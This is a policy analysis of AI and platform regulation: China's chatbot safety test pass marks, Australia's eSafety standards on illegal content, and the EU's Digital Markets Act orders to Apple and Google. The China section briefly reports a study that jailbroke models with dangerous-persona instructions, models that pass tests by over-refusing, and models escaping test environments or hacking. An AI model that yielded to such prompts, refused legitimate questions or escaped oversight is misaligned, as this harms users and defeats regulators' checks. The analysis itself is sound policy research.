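For the first test, people must judge one sample of answers, and the provider must run a check with software such as keyword filters. Both checks must reach 90 percent. A provider may not use a source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy." Reviewers must also check a sample of 4,000 training items by hand and find at least 96 percent of them acceptable.

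A model that refused everything would pass one of the two refusal tests and fail the other. The questions that a model should answer must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs," so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics. They need not include harmless questions about chemistry or computer security, so the test could miss a model that refuses to help a student with either subject.

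Suppose a company's new chatbot gives 97 unsafe answers out of 1,000. It refuses 286 of the 300 questions it should refuse, but also 16 of the 300 it should answer. It narrowly passes the first two tests but fails the third by one question, because 16 refusals are 5.3 percent and the limit is 5 percent. The company trains it to refuse less. On the next attempt, it refuses 14 harmless questions, which is within the limit, but it refuses only 284 of the harmful ones. That is 94.7 percent, so it fails the second test, which requires 95 percent, by one question.

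Differences this small are partly luck. A model that would refuse 470 of the 500 questions in the second bank has a true refusal rate of 94 percent, which is too low. It would still pass on about one in six random samples of 300 questions, and a company that drew five samples would have about a 60 percent chance of at least one pass. Neither version of the standard limits how many samples a company can draw, so the officials' own testing is an important check on the company's.

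### What a company and an official gain from fixed numbers

A company can estimate before filing whether it will pass, and an official can check the result with a list of questions and a few days' work, without understanding how the company trained the model. The pass marks are the same for a startup as for Alibaba. Chinese providers write their own test questions, but the state sets the risks those questions must cover and the score required. Under California's SB 53, a developer with a weak plan can choose both its tests and its passing scores.

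TC260-003 also puts the burden of proof on the provider. The provider can assess itself or hire an outside assessor, but it must report a result for every provision and give evidence wherever it claims to conform. If it assesses itself, the company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the legal review must all sign the report. The 2024 text sensibly let a provider replace a specified measure with another if it proved that the replacement was equally effective, but the 2025 text omits that option.

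Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped the state draft both versions, and DeepSeek joined for the second. Involving companies is one way to help regulators who know less than they do, but it also means that companies helped write the test they have to pass.

The numbers make the test look more certain than it is, because someone has to judge whether each answer is acceptable. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three legal experts judge answers to 249 questions. The experts' agreement was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With that much disagreement, a model scoring near 90 percent could pass with one panel and fail with another. Officials also don't publish what their own tests cover. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed said that the procedure kept changing and could differ between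 companies, which weakens the claim that companies are treated equally.

### Severe risks

TC260-003 has one sentence on the dangers that worry frontier developers. It tells providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk that someone will use a model to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. TC260-003 attaches no test or pass mark to this sentence, and the 2025 standard drops it. A test question about making nerve gas might fit under "other content prohibited by laws," but providers don't have to include one.

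This omission reflects the government's priorities more than any limit of numerical testing, since a government with other priorities could write 500 questions about pathogens. The Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* concludes that Beijing's top priority is controlling information and that providers have lighter duties in advance for other risks. The China Media Project, a research group, argues that standards written in the name of AI safety encode the Communist Party's system of information control.

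A similar test for catastrophic risks would need a different pass mark. A 90 percent score makes sense when each bad answer does a little harm, but one complete answer about a pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The score is also an average across all 31 risks. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on the promotion of terrorism, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. A model could give unsafe answers to all of them and still pass, because it is allowed 100 errors.

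Question-and-answer tests also reveal little about what a model can do when it acts on its own. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said it was doing so because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. None of the 31 risks covers hacking ability, so Z.ai was relying on its own judgment, as an American developer would.

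ChinaTalk points out that the registry generally tracks families of models rather than individual versions. It also does not cover a company's internal use of models or its operations abroad. An unreleased model like the one that broke into Hugging Face would fall outside the registry.

### Training a model to pass

The 2025 standard encourages companies to train directly for the test. As one way to make a model safer, it suggests "using the safety risk test question bank to optimize the model" and then testing it again. Engineers need examples of bad behavior to correct it, but a model's score on questions already used in its training is weak evidence of how it will answer new ones. The monthly updates to the question bank help only if the new questions are really different.

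Cui and colleagues offer some evidence on how much a good score means. They put 2,303 questions to 20 models. Most of the questions came from a public set by two of the standard's drafters, Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute. Five of the 11 foreign models met the compliance threshold. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 scored 98.3 percent, slightly above Alibaba's Qwen3 at 98.0 percent. Chinese models led most clearly on constitutional questions and socialist values. Some models achieved high scores by refusing borderline questions.

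The researchers then instructed the models to adopt a dangerous persona and not to refuse. Average compliance fell from 89 to 61 percent for the foreign models, but only from 97 to 91 percent for the Chinese models. This smaller drop counts against the suspicion that Chinese models have just memorized acceptable answers. But the Chinese models refused 91 percent of the questions under these instructions, so they stayed above the pass mark mostly by declining to answer. The standard does not require providers to test models with instructions of this kind.

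### Revision, and the plans of late 2026

The TC260 committee published its draft in October 2023, three months after the Interim Measures, and the finished document less than five months later. The national standard took another 20 months to come into force and kept the same sample sizes and pass marks for chatbot answers. The published catalog entry lists it as a "recommended" standard. Its bank sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix for reference only, but the 90 percent mark is in the main text. Officials can hold up a filing, which gives the standard much of its practical force.

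By 2026, officials were starting to regulate AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that guidelines issued in May call for mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls in high-risk sectors such as healthcare, and leave low-risk sectors to regulate themselves. In July the government approved work on a mandatory national standard for agents that serve the public. Yi Xin (2026), in *World's First Mandatory National Standard on Agent Safety Formally Approved for Drafting*, explained that the risk had spread from what models write to what they do, and that the standard should turn broad safety limits into testable requirements for market access. The drafters will have to decide how to score an agent's actions, which is harder than scoring text because an agent that behaves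 well in 1,000 staged tasks may still misuse its access in a real one.

A major state-backed Chinese institution added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by the research group Concordia AI. On September 1 a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, urged particular vigilance about models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

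On November 3, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced it would speed up AI legislation and write safety standards covering AI systems from development through use. Báo Mới's *China Plans to Issue a Set of Standards on AI Management* reports that the agency also promised regular reviews to update outdated provisions, transition periods for companies, and industry-specific trial zones where companies can experiment under looser rules. Wang Ruomeng, the official who presented the plans, said developers and operators must disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

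Standards for development could also apply to models that a company uses only internally, which the chatbot tests do not cover. Regular reviews could keep pass marks up to date. But neither Báo Mới nor SBS, a South Korean broadcaster that covered the same briefing, reports any specific test, pass mark or starting date.

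## Australia's replacement of industry codes with its own standards

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 sets up a form of co-regulation in which trade associations write the rules for their own industry, and the eSafety Commissioner can write them instead if a draft is too weak. In 2023, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant rejected two of the eight codes that industry had drafted, and her own binding standards took effect in their place in December 2024. The standards cover some generative AI services, but they deal with illegal content, such as images of child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda, and not with catastrophic risks from AI.

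### How a draft becomes binding

The Act, in force since January 23, 2022, divides the online industry into eight sections, including social media, search engines and app stores. The Commissioner asks the associations that represent a section to draft a code. She can register it only if she is satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards" on every matter of substantial relevance to the community. A registered code binds every company in the section, including those that did not help write it.

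If the eSafety Commissioner refuses a draft industry code, she can set an industry standard after consulting the public. Her *Phase 1 Standards (Class 1A and 1B Material) Regulatory Guidance* (2024) lists the same sanctions for breaking a code or a standard: formal warnings, infringement notices, enforceable undertakings, injunctions and civil penalties.

The safeguards test gives the Commissioner a legal ground for an inadequacy finding, which no official has under California's SB 53. The test is broad, and the Act leaves the judgment to her. She also has broad power to write the replacement. She need only be satisfied that a standard is "necessary or convenient" to provide the safeguards or to regulate the industry section adequately, whereas the EU's proportionality test requires a measure to be necessary. Parliament can strike a standard down, but it let these two stand, and its period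 for striking them down ended on November 18, 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Online Safety Industry Standard 2024 under the Online Safety Act 2021*.

### The two refusals

On April 11, 2022, the Commissioner asked the associations for codes on the most harmful material, and they submitted eight drafts on November 18. On February 9, 2023, she told them that all eight would probably fail. One problem was a drafting error in the code for messaging and gaming services. As the eSafety Commissioner's *Statement of Preliminary Views* (2023) pointed out, the code covered "Australian end-users," while the Act is about end-users in Australia.

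The associations submitted revised codes on March 31. On May 31 the eSafety Commissioner refused two of them, accepted five, and postponed a decision on the eighth, which covered search engines. According to Digital Rights Watch, an Australian advocacy group, she registered that code after amendments to deal with generative AI.

One refused code covered "designated internet services," which include most apps and websites, as well as file storage such as Apple's iCloud and Microsoft's OneDrive. The eSafety Commissioner's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) objected mainly that storage services would not have to look for known images of child sexual abuse or known terrorist material. "Known" means that a specialist organization has already verified the image and recorded its hash, a digital fingerprint. A storage service can compare each file's hash with the list of recorded hashes without anyone looking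 at the file. The draft required high-risk sites, such as pornography sites, to detect known abuse images, but it exempted storage services, even though offenders often share such images by passing around login details for storage accounts.

The Commissioner had suggested adding this duty in February. The associations declined, citing privacy and "key differences in service offerings." She replied that hash matching protects privacy, that many services already used it, and that smaller companies had options they could afford. According to her office, the tools make about one error in 50 billion comparisons.

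She also objected that a storage service could decline to enforce its own terms of use if it believed it could not review what users stored. She feared that companies would judge what they could do by how their services were already built, and would not make practical design changes. The refused messaging code had a similar exemption. It also did not require email and encrypted services to detect known material, even when they were capable of it.

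The Commissioner's findings of inadequacy were easier to make than most that a frontier AI regulator would face. A cheap and accurate tool existed, competitors used it, and industry's own draft required other companies to carry out detection, so the Commissioner did not have to invent a safeguard or prove that it worked. Few safeguards meant to stop an AI model from helping someone make a biological weapon have a comparable record.

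### What replaced the refused provisions

The Commissioner based her standards on the refused drafts and filled the gaps in them, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Explanatory Statement* (2024). On June 19, 2024, she signed the *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) to replace the first code. The changes for storage services were as follows.

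| | Draft refused in May 2023 | Standard in force since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Known child abuse images | No duty to look for them | Must detect and remove them, within limits explained below |
| Known terrorist material | No duty to look for it | Must detect it when users distribute it; in stored files, only if the company suspects it is there and that more than one user has opened it |
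| Better detection tools | No duty to invest | Yearly investment program for services with at least 500,000 monthly users in Australia |
| The company's own terms of use | No duty to enforce them if it considers itself unable to review content | Must enforce them "in an appropriate way" |

The standard is less prescriptive than China's pass marks. It requires "appropriate" systems and technologies for detection and mentions hashing only as an example, so a company can use another method if it is effective. Companies still choose part of the design, as industry wanted, but they can no longer decide that they have nothing to detect.

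The standard also shifts some of the burden of proof. If the Commissioner takes a company to court for failing to enforce its terms, the company must produce evidence of what it did and that its action was appropriate. This is less than a full duty to demonstrate compliance, because it applies only to the duty to enforce terms and the Commissioner must still prove her case overall. Outside court, she can demand a yearly report in which the company confirms, with evidence, that its measures are appropriate. She could not demand the first report until the standard had been in force for a year.

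### Duties on generative AI services

The refused code did not have a separate category for generative AI. The standard has two.

A "high impact generative AI" service is one that people can use to generate material in Australia's most restricted classifications, which include explicit pornography and content too extreme to classify. A service falls outside the category if its controls make the risk of generating such material "immaterial." A chatbot with effective filters can therefore avoid most of the duties, but they still apply to an app that "nudifies" photographs of real people and has no controls to stop its use on images of children. The definition gives companies a reason to build safeguards before officials ask for them. But each company is the first to judge its own controls, and may misjudge them.

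A service in this category must, at a minimum:

- prevent its AI features from producing child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material
- regularly test its models for this risk, and promptly adjust them in response
- make its output distinguishable as AI-generated, for instance by embedding a marker
- automatically detect child sexual abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs, and act on it
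- warn users who look for such images, and direct people to places where they can report them or get help

Services with at least a million monthly users in Australia must also run a yearly program to develop better safeguards.

The duty to test and adjust is the part of the standard most like a frontier safety plan. It specifies the harm and requires testing, but sets no sample size, pass mark or method. Hash matching can't recognize newly generated images, so companies have to rely on less certain tools, such as classifiers. According to a note in the standard, some providers lack full visibility or control over a model, perhaps because another company built it, and should rely on whatever other measures are available.

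The second category is the "model distribution platform," a service that lets users upload AI models for others to obtain, a description that fits Hugging Face. A platform's terms must require uploaders to have taken appropriate steps to minimize the risk that their models will generate child exploitation or pro-terror material. If the platform learns that someone is using a hosted model to generate such material, it must take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model. It does not have to scan for known material or run an investment program.

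The consultation draft would have required platforms to report how many of the models they host could foreseeably produce such material. Companies replied that they could not work this out, and the final text requires them to report only how many models they have found breaking their terms, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Fact sheet* (2024).

The Commissioner also reduced the duties on companies that supply models to other businesses, placing them in the lowest risk tier while the government considered broader AI regulation. A frontier developer that sells access to its model for use in another company's app therefore has few duties under the standard for that part of its business. The company that offers the app to users has most of the duties, even though the developer knows more about the model and can change it.

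### The dispute over encryption

The Commissioner published drafts of both standards on November 20, 2023, and received 51 written submissions. The sharpest disagreement was over end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and recipient can read it. A company whose service uses this encryption cannot check the messages passing through its servers against a list of hashes. It could instead have software on each user's phone check pictures before encrypting them, a method called client-side scanning. Critics object that this builds a surveillance tool into every device, and that criminals or governments could use the tool for other purposes.

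The drafts excused a company from using a detection tool if doing so was not technically feasible, but they did not mention encryption. Privacy groups, large companies and industry associations wanted explicit protection for it. A joint letter published by the Global Encryption Coalition, whose signatories included Access Now, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Internet Architecture Board, drew on research into the dangers of client-side scanning. Some child rights groups, however, worried that the feasibility exception already left companies with too little responsibility.

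While the consultation was still open, the eSafety Commissioner's *Statement on end-to-end encryption and draft industry standards* denied that the drafts required any systemic weakness in encryption, and noted that some encrypted services already scanned their unencrypted parts. The denial did not settle the question, because a company facing penalties has to follow the text of the law rather than a regulator's assurance about it.

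The final text wrote the assurance into law. A company need not use a detection system or technology if:

1. it is not technically feasible;
2. it is not reasonably practicable;
3. it would build a systemic weakness or vulnerability into the service; or
4. on an end-to-end encrypted service, it would create a new ability to decrypt messages or make the encryption less effective.

A company that relies on one of these exceptions must take "appropriate alternative action." The Commissioner can require it to report which technologies it rejected, why, and what it did instead.

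This was a real concession, but it left part of the dispute open. The standard does not mention client-side scanning. Critics argue that such scanning creates a systemic weakness, in which case the third exception would apply. Someone who thinks a phone can check pictures safely could conclude that it does not. The exceptions also apply only to detecting known material. Privacy groups and several companies had asked for the feasibility exception to also cover the separate duty to disrupt and deter abuse. The final text does not extend the exceptions to that duty, although it requires technology for this purpose only where "appropriate."

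The encryption exception also brings back some of the problem that led to the refusal in 2023. A company can again cite its service's design as a reason not to look for illegal images, and a storage company that adds end-to-end encryption may no longer have to scan for them. However, the company must now take some other measure instead and be ready to justify its choice.

### How the limits keep the duties proportionate

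Together, the exceptions and the standard's definition of "appropriate" function much like a proportionality test. The definition takes account of how far a measure would achieve the standard's aim, whether it is proportionate to the risk, and the scale and reach of the service. The first consideration resembles the test's suitability step, and the others resemble its weighing of burden against aim. The standard does not expressly require the least burdensome measure, but a company can choose its own tools and so can pick the cheapest one that works.

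Technical feasibility depends on whether a company can use a tool at all, while reasonable practicability also covers obstacles such as cost and the company's business model. The Commissioner added reasonable practicability after companies argued that feasibility alone was too narrow. She also made clear that expense alone is not an excuse, because the difficulty must be weighed against the severity of the harm.

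A photo storage company with 600,000 monthly users in Australia and no end-to-end encryption might object that hash matching would cost too much. The objection would almost certainly fail, because cheap tools exist and the images record the abuse of children. If the company did use end-to-end encryption, it would not have to break it, but it would still have to take other steps, such as acting on user reports and closing the accounts of repeat offenders. In either case it would need an investment program, because it has more than 500,000 users.

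In the Fedesa case, a court applied the proportionality test to a ban that a public authority had already chosen. Under Australia's standards, the company first applies the limits to itself, and the Commissioner then checks its reasoning. She therefore doesn't have to design a measure for each of thousands of services, but the result depends on facts about cost and engineering that the company knows best.

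The Commissioner ran into this difficulty while writing the standards. Some companies complained that compliance would be a financial burden, but none gave her an estimate when she asked for one. Her office had to adapt figures from a British study of a much broader law, and it admitted that its cost estimates were almost certainly too high. It could not calculate a ratio of benefits to costs, but it still concluded that direct regulation had the greatest net benefit of the three options it compared. That may well be right, but the comparison was a weak test because the other two options were doing nothing and using industry codes like those she had already refused.

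### A general rule, after nearly 19 months

The standards took effect on December 22, 2024, nearly 19 months after the refusals and 32 months after the Commissioner first asked for codes. Her office held off enforcement for another six months except in serious cases, such as deliberate violations. Companies in the two sections therefore faced little pressure from the new rules for more than two years after she found the drafts inadequate. She kept other powers in the meantime, including ordering the removal of particular illegal material.

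Part of the delay comes from the standards' breadth. Each standard binds a whole class of firms, whether or not a particular firm's safeguards were weak, so the Commissioner had to write duties that would suit pornography sites, cloud storage and AI image generators. Her office identified about 200 separate issues in the consultation responses. It estimated that the two standards would impose regulatory costs on about 2,000 Australian services, not counting those based abroad. An order addressed to one company could avoid much of this work, but it would not bind that company's competitors.

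Frontier AI developers may release several generations of models during a 19-month wait. The wait would be shorter if a regulator could impose interim measures while it wrote the general rule, or if companies drafted better codes because they expected the regulator to replace inadequate ones.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. In July 2024 the Commissioner asked industry for another round of codes, to keep children away from pornography and other unsuitable material. In 2025 she registered three and asked for changes to the rest, including protections against chatbots behaving sexually or harmfully with children. She warned that she would write mandatory standards if the revised drafts fell short (eSafety Commissioner, *eSafety registers three industry codes to protect children from pornography*). Industry revised the drafts, and she registered them that September, according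 to an industry statement carried by Medianet (2025). The codes took effect in March 2026, 20 months after her original request. Her threat was credible because she had already carried it out once, though companies may also have agreed to the changes because public concern about chatbots and children was growing.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

When the Commissioner signed the standards, the maximum civil penalty was A$782,500, a trivial sum for Apple or Google. By September 2025, fines for breaking a code could reach A$49.5 million, and the same maximum applies to the standards.

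Her early targets were nudify services. In September 2025 she formally warned a British company whose sites lacked safeguards against making sexual images of children, and in November she announced that the company had blocked Australian users. She also announced that Hugging Face, after her office raised concerns, had changed its terms to require people who upload models to reduce the risk of this kind of misuse. The standard requires every model distribution platform to have such a term. The term was easy for Hugging Face to add, and its value depends on how firmly the company enforces it.

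Other cases relied on different powers. In May 2026 the Commissioner ordered an Argentine nudify service to comply within 14 days or risk a fine of up to A$49.5 million under the new codes protecting children from adult material, according to Swissinfo's *Australia toma acciones contra una plataforma argentina de IA*. FBC News' *Jury out on child ban compliance by social media giants* reported that a court fined X Corp A$650,000, after a legal process that took years, for failing to tell the Commissioner what it was doing about child abuse material. If it takes years to penalize a company for withholding information, a contested case about whether its safeguards were "appropriate" could take longer.

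Under a 2026 amending law, the Commissioner can now act more directly against nudify services by issuing removal and blocking notices for apps and sites made mainly to generate fake nude images, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. When a service's whole purpose is harmful, removing or blocking it makes more sense than arguing over the quality of its filters.

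Large companies have made some improvements. The Commissioner's transparency report of July 2026 found that Google and Snap had taken steps to detect known child abuse material, which was the main duty missing from the codes she refused. It also found "significant gaps" at Apple, Meta and Google, including a failure to use available tools that recognize scripts used in sexual extortion, according to Dawn's *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech response*. The companies had to supply this information under a separate reporting scheme, through which they were already under pressure to fix the same failures, so the improvements are only partly due to the standards.

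## How the EU told Apple and Google what to build

Australia's eSafety Commissioner could replace two weak codes only by writing rules for every company they covered. The European Commission has a narrower and faster power under the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA). It can decide, within six months, what a single company must do to comply. It issued two of these specification decisions to Apple in March 2025 and two to Google in July 2026. The decisions concern competition rather than safety, but they are the most complete real example of officials replacing measures that a large technology company designed for itself.

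The DMA applies to "gatekeepers," companies whose platforms are so large that other businesses can hardly reach customers without them. Much of the dispute with Apple and Google is about Article 6(7), which covers interoperability, the ability of one company's products to work with another's. A gatekeeper that controls an operating system must give other companies, free of charge, the same access to the system's features that its own products have. If an iPhone can show pictures in the notifications it sends to an Apple Watch, it should be able to do the same for a rival's watch.

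### What Article 8 lets the Commission do

Article 8 of the DMA, as published on EUR-Lex, requires a gatekeeper to "ensure and demonstrate" that it meets its obligations, and its measures must be effective in achieving the law's aims. A company therefore cannot comply just by following its own plan, as it can under the three state AI laws. It must report its measures to the Commission within six months of becoming a gatekeeper and update the report every year. It also needs a compliance team that is independent of its business operations and reports to top management. Unlike the compliance director in Braithwaite's scheme, the team's head does not have to tell the government when managers overrule the team.

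If the Commission wants to specify measures itself, it follows a fixed procedure:

1. It opens proceedings, either on its own initiative or because the gatekeeper has asked it to. It can refuse a gatekeeper's request.
2. Within three months, it sends the company its preliminary findings and explains the measures it is considering.
3. It publishes a summary so that rivals, customers and anyone else with an interest can comment. The company has at least 14 days to respond and can see the Commission's file, apart from confidential material.
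4. A committee of EU member states gives an opinion, which does not bind the Commission.
5. Within six months of opening the proceedings, the Commission adopts a binding decision. The measures must be effective, and "proportionate in the specific circumstances of the gatekeeper and the relevant service."

The Commission can reopen a decision if the facts change materially, if the decision was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the measures do not work. Officials will sometimes get a detailed order wrong, and this clause lets them fix it without accusing the company of anything. It also gives companies less reason to hide information, since a company that gets a mild order that way may have to go through the procedure again.

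A gatekeeper can ask the Commission to suspend an obligation, but it must show that, because of exceptional circumstances beyond its control, complying would endanger the economic viability of its EU operations. It can also ask for an exemption on grounds of public health or public security.

### An order without a finding of breach

A specification decision does not conclude that the company broke the law. The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025) explains that the order on Apple's connected devices does not assess the company's compliance and carries no fine. The Commission must give reasons for what it orders, but it does not have to prove fault. The equivalent for a safety plan would be a regulator ordering a replacement measure without first formally finding the plan inadequate.

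Punishing a breach takes a separate procedure, which the Commission aims to finish in 12 months. If a gatekeeper acted intentionally or negligently, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its yearly worldwide revenue, or 20 percent for repeating a similar breach within eight years. It then orders the company to stop and to explain how it plans to comply, so the company still designs the remedy. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about offers outside the App Store. Apple had "failed to demonstrate" that its restrictions were necessary, according to the Commission's *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025).

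A company that ignores a specification decision can face the other procedure, because disobeying the decision is itself a breach. The maximum fines are the same, and the Commission can add a penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily revenue for each day of delay. For a company with annual revenue of $400 billion, roughly Apple's size, the maximum is about $55 million a day. The Commission's case would also be simpler, because it would have to show that Apple had not taken a specified step by the specified date, rather than that Apple's access was not "effective" in general.

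The weakness of an order that assigns no blame is that a company may lose little by waiting for it, since the company can keep the arrangement it prefers until the order arrives. Article 8 also lets the Commission pursue a fine for the same conduct, but the Commission must then run the longer procedure as well.

### Apple's request form

Apple had to comply with the DMA from March 7, 2024. To request interoperability with a feature of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, developers submitted a form, and Apple assessed each request case by case. Developers could not see in advance which features they might get, and had no guarantee of an answer or a date, according to *Civil Society Role Grows in EU’s DMA Case Against Apple* (Kirkwood, 2026). Apple could turn down a request at the start by deciding that the DMA did not cover it, or later by deciding that no solution was feasible. By August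 31, 2024, Apple had received 88 requests but had reportedly released no major feature as a result, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Carrot of the European Commission’s DMA Enforcement*.

*Biting into better interoperability* (Wavesblog, 2025), a competition scholar's close reading of the decision, quotes the Commission's objections to the form in full. The Commission objected that requests take time and cost money, and that developers have to guess which features Apple uses for its own products and may have to reveal their plans to a competitor to ask for them. Above all, it objected that Apple would decide whether, when and how to grant access while having reasons to "refuse, delay, or restrict" it.

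Before turning to a formal order, the Commission tried to persuade Apple, holding more than ten meetings with the company and asking for monthly reports, according to Feasey, Monti and de Streel in *The Anatomy of the DMA Process*. On September 19, 2024, it opened two proceedings, one on features for connected devices such as watches and headphones, and the other on the request process. It sent Apple its preliminary findings on devices on December 18, received 63 public comments on them, and passed all the comments to Apple. Apple replied on January 20, 2025. The Commission adopted both decisions on March 19, six months after opening the proceedings.

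### What Apple had to build, and by when

The decision on connected devices covers nine features. The European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* gives a deadline for each.

| Feature | What Apple had kept for its own products | Deadline for the full measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Pictures, replies and a choice of apps on a watch | June 1, 2026 |
| Background execution | A guarantee that a watch's companion app keeps running | End of 2026 |
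| Automatic audio switching | Headphones that move from a computer to a ringing phone | June 1, 2026; one function by June 1, 2027 |
| Fast direct Wi-Fi | High-speed links between an iPhone and another device | First version in iOS 26; the next within about nine months of a new technical standard |
| Close-range file transfer | Full access to what AirDrop uses | End of 2026 |
| Media casting | Full access to what AirPlay uses | End of 2026 |
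| Near-field chip | Sending payment card details to a ring or bracelet | End of 2025 |
| Pairing by proximity | Setup that starts when a new device comes near | June 1, 2026 |
| Automatic Wi-Fi connection | Use of the networks saved on the phone | End of 2025; fuller network details by June 1, 2026 |

For every feature, other companies' access must work as well as Apple's own, without extra settings or steps for the user. When Apple adds a function to a feature, it must offer that function to other companies as soon as its own products have it. This parity rule spared the Commission the hardest part of writing a technical standard, which is deciding how well something must work. Officials could use the Apple Watch as the standard for notifications on other watches, and that standard will rise whenever Apple improves its own products.

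The second decision lets Apple keep its request system for other existing features but sets new rules for it. If a company that makes a sleep-tracking ring requests access to a feature outside the nine, Apple must say within 20 working days whether the request is eligible and send a project plan within 40. It then has 6, 12 or 18 months to build the solution, depending on the difficulty, and must release it within 24 months in all.

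If Apple refuses, the ring company has 15 working days to appeal to a review board at Apple, which must decide within 30 more working days. An independent expert can then try to settle the dispute within three months, and Apple pays if the other company is small or medium-sized. The expert's recommendation binds Apple only if both sides agree to it, so the ring company could spend about five months on the dispute and still get nothing. But Apple must notify the Commission of every rejection and justify it, so officials learn about a refusal even if the ring company gives up.

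Apple also has to publish yearly figures on requests, let developers track their requests, and keep developers' confidential information from the teams that build its own products. Most of these rules took effect two months after the decision, and the rules on disputes took effect two months after that.

Some of the intended beneficiaries were disappointed. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software that anyone may use and change, had welcomed the Commission's first steps. But it complained in *DMA* (2025) that the final measures had weaker duties on technical documentation and left developers waiting too long for solutions. The two-year wait is long for volunteer projects and many startups.

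### How the Commission argued that the orders were proportionate

Article 8 requires measures to be proportionate but doesn't define the term, so the general EU test applies: suitability, necessity, and a weighing of the burden against the aim. The Fedesa case concerned a whole industry, but here the Commission had to apply the test to one company's engineering.

The Commission could show fairly easily that the measures were suitable. Developers had asked for the features, Apple's own products already used them, and the Commission had invited comments on whether the measures were technically feasible. It also drew on solutions and deadlines that Apple had proposed. A company that expects an order has a reason to share what it knows, because otherwise officials will write the order without its help.

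The strongest evidence on necessity is what the Commission chose not to specify. It had listed serious faults in request systems, yet it accepted one for existing features because Apple had not designed them with outside access in mind. It expects Apple to build access into features released after the decision, since Apple can plan for it from the start. For the nine device features, where requests and comments had already shown that access was inadequate, the Commission skipped the request system and ordered the results directly. Wavesblog describes the two decisions as giving Apple more precise instructions where its approach had more clearly failed.

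The Commission also based its orders partly on Apple's circumstances. It argued that Apple runs a largely closed system of hardware, software and services, and had not taken "proactive steps" to open it. Because Apple had chosen to make others ask for access, the Commission could order it to handle their requests fairly. The same order might be excessive for a company whose system was already open.

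Apple argued that the measures would interfere with its fundamental rights and intellectual property. The Commission replied that Apple had not given enough evidence of interference, and that none of the measures would let a developer copy Apple's technology or see its source code, as Kirkwood reports. In favor of the measures, the Commission cited the way Apple's integrated products lock in their users, and Apple's own estimate that most iPhones in the EU connect to another device at some point. Apple later asked to be excused from five of nine requirements on grounds of privacy, security and intellectual property. The Commission rejected its arguments as "generic and hypothetical," according to the magazine of the retailer Galaxus.

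The burden of proof mattered a lot here because a company can easily claim that an order will cause serious harm, and outsiders find such claims hard to refute. The DMA requires the company to justify its restrictions, so the Commission could reject claims that came without evidence.

### Apple's challenge in court

Apple said the new rules were "bad for our products," while the Commission said the decisions gave the company regulatory certainty (MacRumors' *Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products'* (2025)). Apple then challenged each decision in a separate case at the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. It argues that the Commission exceeded its powers, misread Article 6(7), and made mistakes in ordering technical measures for Wi-Fi, audio switching and pairing, according to MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025).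 It also argues that Article 6(7) itself is disproportionate and conflicts with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In May 2026 the FSFE announced it had permission to take part in the case about the request process.

On July 8, 2026, the General Court dismissed a different set of cases, in which Apple contested its status as a gatekeeper. Apple had also challenged the interoperability provision in those cases, but the judges ruled that challenge inadmissible, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, so they did not decide whether the provision is lawful. The case about the specification decision was still open in late July, more than a year after the decision, according to FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026). Suing does not in itself suspend an EU order, so Apple's deadlines kept running, and several passed before any judge had ruled on whether the measures were proportionate.

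### Rival assistants on Android

The Google decision of July 16, 2026, concerns AI more directly. About 60 percent of mobile users in Europe use phones that run Google's Android. On these phones, Google's assistant, Gemini, can do things that rival assistants cannot, such as wake at a spoken phrase while the screen is off, draw on what the user is looking at, and carry out tasks inside other apps. The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026, published draft measures in April, and issued its decision 11 days before the six-month deadline.

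A second decision on the same day requires Google to share search data with other search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search. The Commission may amend this decision, particularly the methods for anonymizing the data, in light of market developments and independent evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

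The Android decision requires Google to let users open a rival assistant as easily as Gemini, by voice or with the home button. If the user consents, the rival assistant must be able to use what is on the screen, the phone's sensors and data from other apps. It must also be able to carry out tasks, for example by opening a supermarket's app and ordering everything on a shopping list. And it must have fair access to the phone's computing power, including AI models that run on the phone.

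The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, named after Google's parent company, stresses that the decision does not prescribe the exact technical implementation. The decision also requires nothing beyond what a phone's hardware can already do. For example, rivals must be given access to the chip for constant voice detection only on phones that have one. Both limits make the order easier to defend as proportionate.

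The European Commission (2026) said during the consultation that comments might change the draft. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) compares the draft with the final text and finds that most of the changes gave Google more leeway.

| | Draft, April 2026 | Final decision, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
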